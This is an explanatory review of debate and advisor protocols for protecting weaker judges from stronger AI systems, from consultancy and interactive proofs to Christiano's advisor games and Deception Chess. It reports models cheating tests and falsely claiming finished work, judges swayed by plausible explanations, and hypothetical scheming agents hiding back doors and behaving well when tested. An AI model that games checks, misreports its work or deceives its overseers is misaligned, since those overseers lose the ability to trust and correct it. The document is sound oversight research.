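# Debate and advisor protocols for protecting a weaker judge from a stronger AI

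## Why does a judge need protection from a stronger AI?

Debate and advisor protocols are procedures for getting dependable answers from an AI system that is more capable than whoever must decide whether to believe it. They are one approach to a problem researchers call scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of this problem. Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making good use of limited human oversight while training AI models, which is a problem of time and attention. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues focused instead on ability, and defined it as the problem of supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

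In practice the two tend to occur together. For example, a manager might ask an AI agent to rebuild a company's billing system. A few days later the agent returns forty thousand lines of code, a page explaining the design and a note that all the tests pass. Reading the code properly would take months, but the manager has to accept or reject it by Friday. The manager can open a few files, try some sample invoices and question the agent, which answers every question fluently.

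This situation is now common. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a similar example of people rating code when they cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Protocols meant to help are still mostly a research subject, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading lab using one in production.

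The manager here is the judge, a person or less capable AI that must decide which answer or advice to accept. The agent is the advisor, a stronger AI that proposes an answer and argues for it. The capability gap is the difference in ability between them.

### What the judge's approval pays for

Suppose the advisor earns something each time the judge accepts its answer. It might be a fee or, for an AI in training, a score that the training process pushes upward. Write *a* for the chance that the judge accepts a right answer and *b* for the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An advisor that is right with probability *p* wins acceptance with probability

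*b* + *p*(*a* − *b*).

Each gain in the advisor's accuracy therefore raises its acceptance rate by *a* − *b* times that gain, where *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong answers the judge accepts. If the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the acceptance rate by 0.9 points, so honest work is well rewarded. If the judge accepts 80% of both, extra accuracy doesn't raise the rate. But anything that makes the judge equally more likely to accept right and wrong answers raises the acceptance rate by that same amount, however often the advisor is wrong.

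Manipulation is winning agreement by means that do not depend on the claim being true, and it can look innocent. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI judges whether proposed answers to questions about images were correct. The judges saw the same answers with and without an ordinary, sensible-sounding explanation. The explanations raised average acceptance of right answers from 76.7% to 87.4%, and of wrong answers from 57.6% to 70.3%. Arguments written with deliberate persuasion techniques did no better on average than plain explanations.

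There are several reasons to expect the difference between *a* and *b* to shrink as advisors improve. A more capable advisor takes on harder work and produces more elaborate output, so the judge finds fewer of the mistakes in it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training for human approval makes this worse, because it removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. People are also prone to automation bias, which means they tend to assume that a machine's output is right and neglect evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) predicts more undue deference when evaluators believe that the system knows more than they do. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, using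 skill ratings like those of chess players, and estimates that the overseer's chance of success falls as the system gets stronger.

The gap may not be the whole explanation, though. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when an AI judge approved their solutions. Most of the judges were larger than the models they judged. Judges that were initially better at telling right solutions from wrong ones came to accept fewer wrong ones, but with only 12 pairings Wang could not separate the effect of that skill from the effect of the gap. Even a stronger judge can accept a fluent mistake. One judge had almost five times as many parameters as the model it judged, yet it approved a solution that correctly counted three children's pictures as 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

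### Error, learned persuasion and deception

The billing code could be bad for quite different reasons, and what helps against one may do little against another.

The agent may have made an honest error. AI errors do not always resemble human ones, which makes them harder to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that tests another model for hidden disloyalty but names the test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to that model. Protecting against honest errors means creating more chances to find them, and the advisor can help with this. The manager can ask which parts of the code are least certain, or have a second system review it. But AI systems with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes, so the second opinion may be worth less than it seems.

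Training can also produce an advisor that is good at convincing people, even if nobody wanted that and the system has no plan to mislead. The forum essay *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that developers who train on naive customer feedback will tend to get systems that tell customers what they want to hear. How often this happens in ordinary training is less clear. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on human approval left a model no more accurate at reading comprehension, while time-pressed human evaluators accepted its wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often. A later re-examination on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious bugs. The training had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information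 to answer the question. With the full stories restored and a newer model, accuracy rose to 72% in the one setting retested and the effect vanished, although the researchers did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Protecting the judge in this case means changing training so that it no longer rewards false answers, however well they read.

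Deliberate deception is the hardest case. Bowkis and colleagues call an AI scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming agent could put a back door in the billing code file that the manager is least likely to open, and behave well whenever it recognised a test. Asking it where the weak points are would be useless. Protection has to work whatever the advisor does, even if it knows exactly how the judge will check. A second AI reviewer helps only if the two AIs do not cooperate.

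The judge often cannot tell which of these it is facing. According to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. Isolated behaviour of this kind is not scheming by their definition, but it would look the same to a manager reading "all tests pass".

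### One decision or a training signal

In the example so far, the advisor is a finished product, the manager accepts or rejects its work, and a wrong verdict leads to one bad release. Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train the advisor. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, developers usually train a second model to predict those ratings, and then they adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human ratings with an AI judge's ratings.

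A judge's weaknesses matter much more in training, because over thousands of rounds a model can learn to exploit a weakness that a single advisor would find only occasionally. This is reward hacking, in which the model exploits systematic errors in the reward instead of learning the intended task. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, because rejection withholds a reward while acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine.

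Most experiments nevertheless test protocols on single decisions, because this takes far fewer resources than training. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe their tests as a proxy for usefulness in training. Good results in such tests are encouraging, but they come from advisors that have not yet had the chance to adapt to the judge.

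### Baselines and measures

The simplest baseline is direct question answering, in which the judge answers without an AI's help. A protocol is useful only if the judge does better with it than under this baseline. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In debate, two AIs argue against each other before the judge, and one wins only if the other loses.

Consultancy comes in two versions. Experimenters often assign the advisor a side, making it defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always agrees scores 50%. In open consultancy, the advisor picks its own side, so a judge that always agrees scores the same as the advisor would alone. Open consultancy is usually a tougher baseline for debate to beat, and it is closer to the manager's situation. To make the judge weaker than the AIs, some experimenters use a less capable judge, while others give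 the AIs information the judge lacks, such as a story that only the AIs can read.

Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is the usual score, but it can be high even when the judge catches no errors. If an advisor is right on 90 questions out of 100 and the judge accepts every answer, the judge is 90% accurate and has missed all ten errors. The 14 judges in Cai and colleagues' experiment showed a milder form of this problem. Adding explanations lowered their accuracy by less than two points, from 58.3% to around 56.5%, but their rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. Accuracy fell so little because the judges also accepted more right answers. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate even though it accepted more wrong answers. A further analysis found that the judges became more willing to accept answers, with no clear average change in their ability to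 tell right from wrong.

Some researchers therefore report other measures alongside or instead of accuracy. The simplest is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores. The judge that accepted everything would have a macro-F1 of about 47%, compared with its accuracy of 90%. Kenton and colleagues, in their 2026 training study, use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth and is zero when they give no information about it.

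### Provers and verifiers

All these figures describe how a judge did against the particular advisors in an experiment. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a stricter standard. In its model, a powerful prover makes a claim and a limited verifier checks it.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) illustrates the idea with a conference schedule. Fitting hundreds of talks into rooms without a clash can be very hard, but checking one requirement, such as whether a certain speaker is ever in two rooms at once, takes a minute, so an organiser who could never have produced the schedule can still test it.

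A checking procedure needs two properties. Completeness means that when the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it with high probability. Soundness means that when the claim is false, the verifier almost always rejects it, whatever the prover does. Soundness is needed to protect against deliberate deception because it holds regardless of the prover's motives.

Easy checks do not guarantee soundness. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and the organiser checks 30 of them at random. If the schedule breaks ten requirements, the organiser will miss all ten only about 2% of the time, but if it breaks just one, the organiser will miss it 70% of the time, so a dishonest prover would break just one. Adding a second, opposing AI is appealing largely because it might point the organiser directly to the broken requirement.

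Human verifiers also make mistakes, although classical theory assumes they don't. Zhang and colleagues model these mistakes and find that each added check helps guard against false claims but also creates another chance to reject a true one. An organiser who raises a false alarm on one check in fifty, and rejects the schedule at the first alarm, would accept a flawless schedule only about 55% of the time after 30 checks.

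Their model covers claims that are definitely true or false, and the billing code only partly fits it. The manager can check whether a new invoice matches the old one. But whether the design will still be workable in three years is a matter of judgement, and there is no list of requirements to sample from.

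## Can a judge safely rely on one AI advisor?

The simplest way to bring a stronger AI into a decision is consultancy, which is roughly how people already use chatbots. The advisor argues for its answer and replies to questions until the judge has heard enough or runs out of time. The judge then decides based only on an impression of the conversation.

Suppose the manager with the new billing system asks whether refunds work. The agent says that it tested them and shows five that came out right to the penny. This is all true, but the agent tested a hundred refunds and three failed. Five refunds drawn at random would include a failure about 14% of the time, so five good ones would be weak evidence that refunds work. If the agent picks the five, they will include a failure only if it chooses to show one, and the manager can't tell from five correct refunds how they were selected.

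The agent also has a lot of control over what gets discussed. If it presents the rebuild as a matter of getting the totals to match, the manager may never think to ask who can now read the customer records. Questions help only when the judge knows what to ask, and even then the answers come from the same advisor. Asking the agent how it reached its conclusion doesn't solve this, because Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's explanation may not describe how it actually produced the answer.

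Consultancy can work very well with an honest advisor, who would mention the three failures without being asked, but it gives the judge little protection from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues note that human judges in earlier experiments made many mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, and that AI judges also did worse with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

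### Why it isn't enough to watch for persuasion

The October 2026 study by Cai and colleagues suggests that a judge would gain little protection from being wary of anything that sounds like a sales pitch. Explanations made the 14 AI judges roughly 13 percentage points less likely to reject wrong answers, and deliberate persuasion had no more effect than a plain justification. The persuasive arguments drew on 41 techniques, including threats. Three AI raters scored how much rhetoric each technique added, and the scores did not correlate with how badly the techniques misled the judges.

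The judges responded to coherent support for the particular answer, not just to extra text. Generic filler made them slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much more likely to reject it. Unfortunately, a good advisor also provides coherent support for its answer.

Plausible explanations swayed judges even when they had been sure an answer was wrong. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept that answer 36–39% of the time, compared with 10% for filler. On a set of easy questions, which the judges could answer themselves with 93% accuracy, persuasive explanations lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

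One variation resembles a consultant picking the evidence. On a separate set of questions about photographs, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around whatever object the proposed answer named, even when the answer was wrong. The box directed the judges' attention but added no support for a wrong answer. Judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 57.5% when they saw an explanation alone, and 50.3% when they saw both the explanation and the box.

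Seeing explanations lowered the open-source judges' rate of rejecting wrong answers by about 20 points on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers (although Luna was misled on the photographs). Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but it raised one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1.0. The judges couldn't ask questions, so the study covers only the opening argument of a consultancy. A good question might help a judge catch some of the wrong answers it would otherwise accept.

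Those explanations came from a model that nobody had trained to fool these judges. Wen and colleagues studied the effect of such training in 2024, in an experiment that people often cite as a natural example of AI learning to mislead. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten for each program. Training raised human approval by 6 to 9 points on the stories and 14 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators' false positive rate on programs rose by 18 points. According to the evaluators' feedback, the trained story model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and the trained programming model wrote less readable code that was partly wrong but still passed the evaluators' own tests.

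Bugs discovered later make the story results hard to interpret. Besides the shortened stories, a re-examination on ICLR Blogposts by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found that the model assigning rewards never received the story at all, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't read everything either. But the model being rewarded usually couldn't have known the right answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model that could earn its reward by being correct. The programming results have a milder version of the problem. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a tight length limit may have pushed the model towards dense code. Nobody has rerun the programming experiment with these faults fixed.

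### Counting only passed checks

In all these experiments, the judges relied partly on how good a case sounded. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a protocol that still uses a single advisor but gives no weight to how good its case sounds. The judge counts only the checks it has carried out as evidence.

The judge first fixes the claim and any records it refers to. In each round, the judge picks a check at least partly at random, asks the advisor for the details needed to run it, and runs it. If the check fails, the judge rejects the claim and ends the review. If it passes, the judge adds to a running total of evidence, and accepts the claim once the total reaches a threshold set in advance. If the rounds run out before then, the judge rejects the claim. The judge can also ask questions just to understand something, but these use up rounds and the answers don't count as evidence.

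To work out how much a pass is worth, let *q* be the highest chance that a properly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest chance that the judge performs the check properly. A false claim then passes the check, as the judge really carries it out, with probability at most

*r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/*r*. The judge accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the judge's tolerated risk of accepting a false claim.

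This works because the evidence for a false claim never grows on average. Each round multiplies it by 1/*r* with probability at most *r*, and otherwise reduces it to zero. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays games that are fair or worse has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. For the same reason, the evidence for a false claim has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a threshold of 20, however the advisor adapts its answers.

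Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- **False claims:** the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most *δ*, whatever strategy the advisor uses.
- **True claims:** if the advisor is honest, the judge accepts a true claim with at least the probability that, in every round needed, the advisor gives an adequate answer and the judge performs the check properly. This assumes that the evidence can reach the threshold before the rounds run out.

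Suppose the billing agent claims that its new system applies the tax rules correctly, and any mistake in applying them would make at least a quarter of the company's invoices wrong. In each round, the manager draws an invoice at random, asks the agent for its working, and checks the result against the rules. A false claim passes each check with probability at most 0.75. To keep the risk of false acceptance below 5%, the evidence has to reach 20. The manager needs eleven passes, which bring it to 23.7, because ten bring it only to 17.8. A false claim would pass all eleven checks with probability at most about 4% (0.75^11 ≈ 0.042).

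Suppose the manager wrongly fails a good invoice 2% of the time. A true claim passes all eleven checks with probability 0.98 to the eleventh power, or about 80%, so the manager rejects about one sound system in five. (If the manager also wrongly passes bad invoices 2% of the time, *r* becomes 0.755 and the risk of false acceptance rises to about 4.5%.) Getting that risk below 1% takes 17 checks, which a true claim has only about a 71% chance of passing.

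### What the guarantees depend on

Most of the protection in this example depends on the assumption that a mistake would spoil a quarter of the invoices, which the protocol cannot establish. Eleven random draws could easily miss a mistake that affected only customers in one small country. Anyone applying the protocol has to supply a value of *q* for their own case and show that it holds whatever the advisor says. They also have to supply *c*, the judge's reliability, and, for the guarantee about true claims, a lower limit on how often an honest advisor gives an adequate answer.

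For many tasks, a realistic estimate of *q* is discouraging. For the conference schedule that might break one of its 100 requirements, Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who performs 90% of checks properly would need more than 300 checks to get the risk below 5%, and would almost certainly raise a false alarm along the way.

Some claims allow much better checks. In Freivalds' check, for example, a checker tests a claimed product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers and comparing the results. This catches a wrong product at least half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with doing the whole multiplication by hand, given the same total effort. They assume that a person does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% risk of accepting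 a wrong product. The five checks reduce that risk to 3.3%, but the guaranteed rate of accepting right products also falls slightly, to 91.1%. These figures depend on guesses about how tiring each task is. If the full multiplication were somewhat easier, it would also meet the targets for both rejecting wrong products and accepting right ones.

The protocol lets judges follow hunches, as long as they fix the chance of a random check before each round. For example, the manager could toss a coin each round, checking a random invoice on heads and a suspicious one on tails. The guarantee would still hold even if the suspicions never uncovered an error. But each pass would provide less evidence, so the manager would need 23 passes instead of 11, even with perfect checking.

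The value of *c* may be the hardest to justify. An average success rate from a trial isn't enough, because *c* has to hold at every point in the conversation. An advisor could also give accurate answers in a form that makes mistakes likely. The guarantee covers only one review of one claim. If an agent can keep submitting revised false claims, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, it has about an even chance of having one accepted within 14 attempts.

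Nobody has yet tested the protocol with people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI questioned another, but without the prescribed checks or the threshold. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to a hard science question, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it 6% of the time, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model. On still harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers without revision, but only 25% of its right ones. Free questioning without known error rates is a form of consultancy, and these questions seem to have been too hard for the judge.

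Other researchers prove guarantees for a single advisor by treating human judgements as an oracle that defines the right answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) adds a verifier that can return the AI to an earlier point in the exchange.

### Training an advisor to be checkable

Zhang and colleagues treat the advisor as fixed and design checks around it. Another option is to train the advisor to produce work that is easier to check.

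In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

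Their alternative sets a large prover against a small verifier that learns to predict which solutions are correct. The researchers instruct the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one earns it for wrong solutions that do. The researchers then train a fresh verifier on a mixture that includes the latest sneaky solutions, and repeat the cycle.

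Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. People who took no part in the training became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's, because its errors went from obvious nonsense to a single subtle mistake, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. The evidence that they got worse comes from a pilot study with some design flaws. So the training makes a person safer with an advisor that is trying to help and probably less safe with one that isn't, and it doesn't help the person tell which one they have.

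The results also depended on the capability gap. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped getting harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they can't rule out poor tuning. The method also needs an answer key, which the manager with the billing code doesn't have.

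Readable solutions were also less accurate, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They split the job between a solver, which learns to get the answer right, and a translator, which rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. With much smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues used, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right on its own and 56.9% with the translator, while their version of the older method reached only 22.3%. They ran no test with people, so it isn't clear how much easier the translations are for a human to check. When the solver is wrong, the translator has to make the best case it can for the wrong answer, just as a sneaky prover would, and the method relies on the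 verifier to catch the error.

Other recent work focuses on the verifier. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies how to train a verifier that checks reasoning step by step, with guarantees that hold even if an adversary writes the steps. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses a gap in earlier tests, many of which relied on people or strong models to judge whether reasoning was readable. Reasoning can seem coherent at every line but still skip a step that only a stronger model could fill in.

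For some software, developers can replace the trained verifier with an exact one. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model writes programs along with proofs that they meet a formal specification, and a conventional program checks the proofs. The training reward comes from data that the model can't fake, so the model isn't rewarded for writing that merely sounds plausible. This is about as close to soundness as a single advisor gets at present. But someone still has to write the specification, and if it contains the wrong tax rate, billing code that is proven to meet it will still calculate the wrong tax.

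### When the advisor asks the questions

So far the judge has had a claim to check, but sometimes the advisor instead has to find out what the judge wants, and there is no reference answer for that. In Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, a theoretical proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, the AI learns a user's values and beliefs by asking questions. The aim is for the AI to act as well as possible according to those values, given what the user knows.

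The AI writes each question in a formal language that can describe the world, the user's values, and even ways of manipulating the user. Few people could read this language, so the AI adds a translation into ordinary language and has to convince the user that the two match. The user can reject the translation, or accept it and answer the question if they can. The user can also ask the AI questions, with the same kind of translation in the other direction.

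The AI could manipulate the user by wording a question to produce whatever answer it would find convenient. Kosoy's main safeguard is quantilization, in which the AI picks at random from the ordinary questions it rates best, rather than always asking the one it rates highest. If one ordinary question in a million would manipulate the user, and the AI picks from the top 1%, then at most one in ten thousand of its questions will be manipulative. This assumes that finding a useful question takes much less searching than finding a harmful one. Over time the AI should also learn to recognize manipulation and get better at avoiding it.

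Quantilization does less to prevent misleading translations, so Kosoy adds an element of debate, in which the AI must also write the best case against its own translation. An earlier idea of Kosoy's shows why this is needed. The AI would learn from how people responded to its advice, and could only give advice that a human might plausibly give. Kosoy came to think this was too weak because the AI could still give every argument for a position and none against it, as in consultancy.

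Kosoy acknowledges that problems remain. People change their minds, sometimes for no clear reason, and Kosoy's way of handling this works only if the AI can model the user's beliefs accurately. If those beliefs are too complicated for the AI to model, the guarantee no longer holds, and the AI might be powerful enough to do great harm without being able to tell that it shouldn't. Kosoy therefore suggested also requiring that running the AI never leave things worse than a safe default would. But this seems to conflict with the use of debate, because the AI can learn how the user answers a question but can never be certain that no rebuttal would change the user's mind. Kosoy's later overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes a different protocol for learning a user's values, called Physicalist Superimitation.

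## Can a judge tell a friendly advisor from a hostile one?

A lone advisor can leave out whatever counts against its answer, and the judge may never find out. A second advisor that wants the opposite result has a reason to point it out. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate, turned this idea into a precise game in *Advisor games*. The essay is undated but probably from around February 2016, since its series, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, had an index page by then.

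In each round, two advisors each propose a decision on a task too hard for the judge to do alone. The friendly advisor wants the judge's decision to turn out well, and the hostile one wants it to turn out badly. The judge doesn't know which is which, but can question both before accepting one of the two proposals. A solution consists of an algorithm for the friendly advisor and a procedure for the judge. It succeeds only if the judge does well whatever the hostile advisor does, a requirement much like soundness.

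Christiano's main example is medical diagnosis. Two AI systems see a patient's symptoms and test results, and each tries to convince the judge of a different diagnosis. They can explain their reasoning, cite the past cases they relied on, and point out problems with each other's diagnosis. Christiano wanted to use the game to define when an AI's decisions are understandable. By this standard, a computer vision system is understandable if it can convince a blind person that its output is correct.

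Asking a person to settle every disagreement is often impractical, for example when a robot has to decide how to move one joint during a fraction of a second. Christiano therefore adds a version with an arbiter, a very simple and fast program that makes each decision in the judge's place. The arbiter can't do the task or tell good answers from bad ones. It lets the advisors try to resolve their disagreement, and calls in the human judge only if they fail. It also remembers the advisors from round to round, so it can learn to ignore one that keeps giving bad advice. A good solution now has to produce good decisions with few calls to the human.

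### Checking the computation instead of the answer

Christiano noticed that a judge can win this game without understanding anything about the decision. Suppose the friendly advisor always reports the output of a particular diagnostic program, and the judge knows this and trusts the program. When the advisors disagree, the judge only has to work out which of them ran the program correctly.

This takes little effort. Suppose the program runs for 1,048,576 (2^20) steps, and the advisors agree on the patient data it started from but disagree about the result. The judge asks each of them for the contents of the computer's memory after step 524,288. If their answers match, they diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. Either way, half as many steps remain, with a starting point that both advisors accept and an end point that they dispute. The next question leaves 262,144 steps, and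 after 20 questions one is left. The judge carries out that step, which might be a single addition, and sees who got it wrong. A program twice as long would need only one more question.

Each advisor can send a short fingerprint of its memory instead of the whole memory. The fingerprint is built from the fingerprints of the memory's parts, in a structure called a Merkle tree. The advisor can later reveal the few numbers needed for the disputed step and prove that they belong to the memory it described earlier, so it can't change its claims about that memory partway through.

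*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for customers who pay outside companies to train neural networks. Two companies train the same model, and if their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation within it. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Different chips can round the same sum differently, so the researchers also had to write software that makes every machine do its arithmetic in the same order. This added around 60% to the computing resources needed to train one small language model.

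*Verde* lets a customer confirm that a company carried out the training as ordered, but not that the customer ordered the right training. Christiano's diagnostic program has the same problem. If it misdiagnoses children because its developers trained it only on adults, the judge will verify that the friendly advisor ran it correctly and then accept the wrong diagnosis. The judge no longer has to trust the advisor but still has to trust the algorithm, which the game was meant to make unnecessary.

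### Christiano's patches

Christiano suggested four ways to rule out this solution. One is to limit how much the advisors can record from their training, or how much time they have to repeat it. They could not then prove they had trained the program as agreed, and would have to defend the diagnosis more directly. A second is to keep the judge from knowing anything about the friendly advisor's algorithm or how well different algorithms perform, apart from a short briefing on how to read the advisors' explanations. A third is to make the judge use a simple procedure that would work for many tasks and algorithms. Failing that, people could leave the rules alone, inspect each proposed solution, and reject any that amounts to trusting the algorithm.

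Christiano found all of these patches plausible but none very satisfactory, because they are much vaguer than the original game. It is hard to say how long a briefing can be before it tells the judge which algorithm to trust. Anyone inspecting solutions would already need to know what a fair one looks like, which is roughly what the game was supposed to define. He saw little point in choosing a patch until someone had an algorithm that might satisfy one.

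The judge could also test the advisors' models. Each advisor commits to a model, the judge picks random test cases, and the model that does better wins. This works well if later cases resemble the test cases, but a hostile advisor could submit a model built to pass the tests and fail afterwards. Such a model would probably be more complicated, so the judge could also penalize complexity. Christiano considered this very brittle, because a hostile advisor could still win by finding a model that was slightly simpler or scored slightly better on the tests.

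Having two advisors can at least reduce the number of tests a judge must run. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact, where checking one prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. A researcher working alone would need on the order of 10,000 experiments to be confident of picking a model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the better one's. With two advisors, at least one of them honest, a single experiment is enough. The researcher draws the test proteins at random and asks both advisors for every result. If the advisors disagree on any result, the researcher runs one of the disputed experiments and accepts all the other results from the advisor who was right.

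This approach examines the models themselves, but it requires a question that an experiment can settle and test cases that represent the ones that matter. It also gets much harder when both models are nearly perfect and the researcher wants one whose error rate is only slightly higher, in proportion, than the better one's. Canetti and colleagues give a protocol for this case that still needs only one experiment, but they show that the advisors' work can grow exponentially with input size.

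### Chess advisors of unknown loyalty

Chess is a convenient way to study the problem with real people, because computers play much better than any human and can show afterwards which advice was good. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed training AI chess advisors, or "oracles", some to help the player win and others to make the player lose. In the basic version, the player gets one oracle at random and knows the odds that it is friendly, which are low enough that always ignoring it would be better than always obeying it. The player chooses a move, hears the advice, and then keeps the original move or switches.

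Miller and colleagues wanted to know how low the chance of an oracle being friendly must be before a player does best to ignore it. A cut-off of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. They also suggested having a friendly and a hostile oracle debate in front of the player, which is close to Christiano's game. They didn't build any of these oracles.

A friendly oracle can prove its loyalty only by doing something that a hostile one wouldn't do. Announcing its loyalty isn't enough, because a hostile oracle would say the same thing. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a player who can open two of many doors. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. An oracle that knows what is behind each door recommends one before each choice. A friendly oracle can recommend the door with the great prize first. A hostile oracle would never do that, because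 the most it could gain is the chance to keep the player from the small prize. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the oracle's next recommendation.

Now suppose one door hides a trap that goes off only if the player opens it second, and that does much more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle would give away the great prize to win the player's trust, so a good first recommendation no longer shows that the oracle is friendly. This is a problem for any judge who relies on an advisor's record, including Christiano's arbiter, because a long run of good advice is weak evidence of loyalty if a single later decision matters more than all the earlier ones.

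### Deception Chess

In 2023, users of the forum LessWrong tried a version of this with human advisors. Under the proposal, a weak player would face a chess program with advice from three stronger players, without knowing which one was honest and which two were trying to make the player lose. A user called Zane organised and ran two games. LessWrong's *Chess* index dates the proposal to 25 October and the report on the first game, *Deception Chess*, to 3 November.

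Zane was the honest advisor in the first game. The advisors were rated roughly 1500–1600 on the US Chess Federation's scale, while the player, Alex, was rated 800–900 and the program perhaps 1200–1300. Alex won after about two and a half hours, but at the end was 70% confident that one of the deceptive advisors was the honest one.

That advisor had mostly suggested good moves, planning to betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the advisor never got the chance. At move 21, Zane recommended an aggressive queen move. The deceptive advisor thought it was the best move available but claimed to worry that the queen might get trapped, so Alex played something safer. A chess engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake and made the deceptive advisor look more trustworthy. Near the end, Zane suggested a pawn move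 that would have simplified the game into an easy win, but it involved a sacrifice, and the others found it suspicious.

The second game had a larger gap in skill. The player was new to chess, while the three advisors were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. This time the player lost. At move 22, with time running short, a deceptive advisor suggested capturing a rook with a knight. The honest advisor objected strongly, but the player made the capture immediately and lost the queen on the next move. Afterwards the player was sure the advisor who suggested the capture was a liar, but hadn't realised there was a second liar. When told, the player correctly named the other one with 90% confidence.

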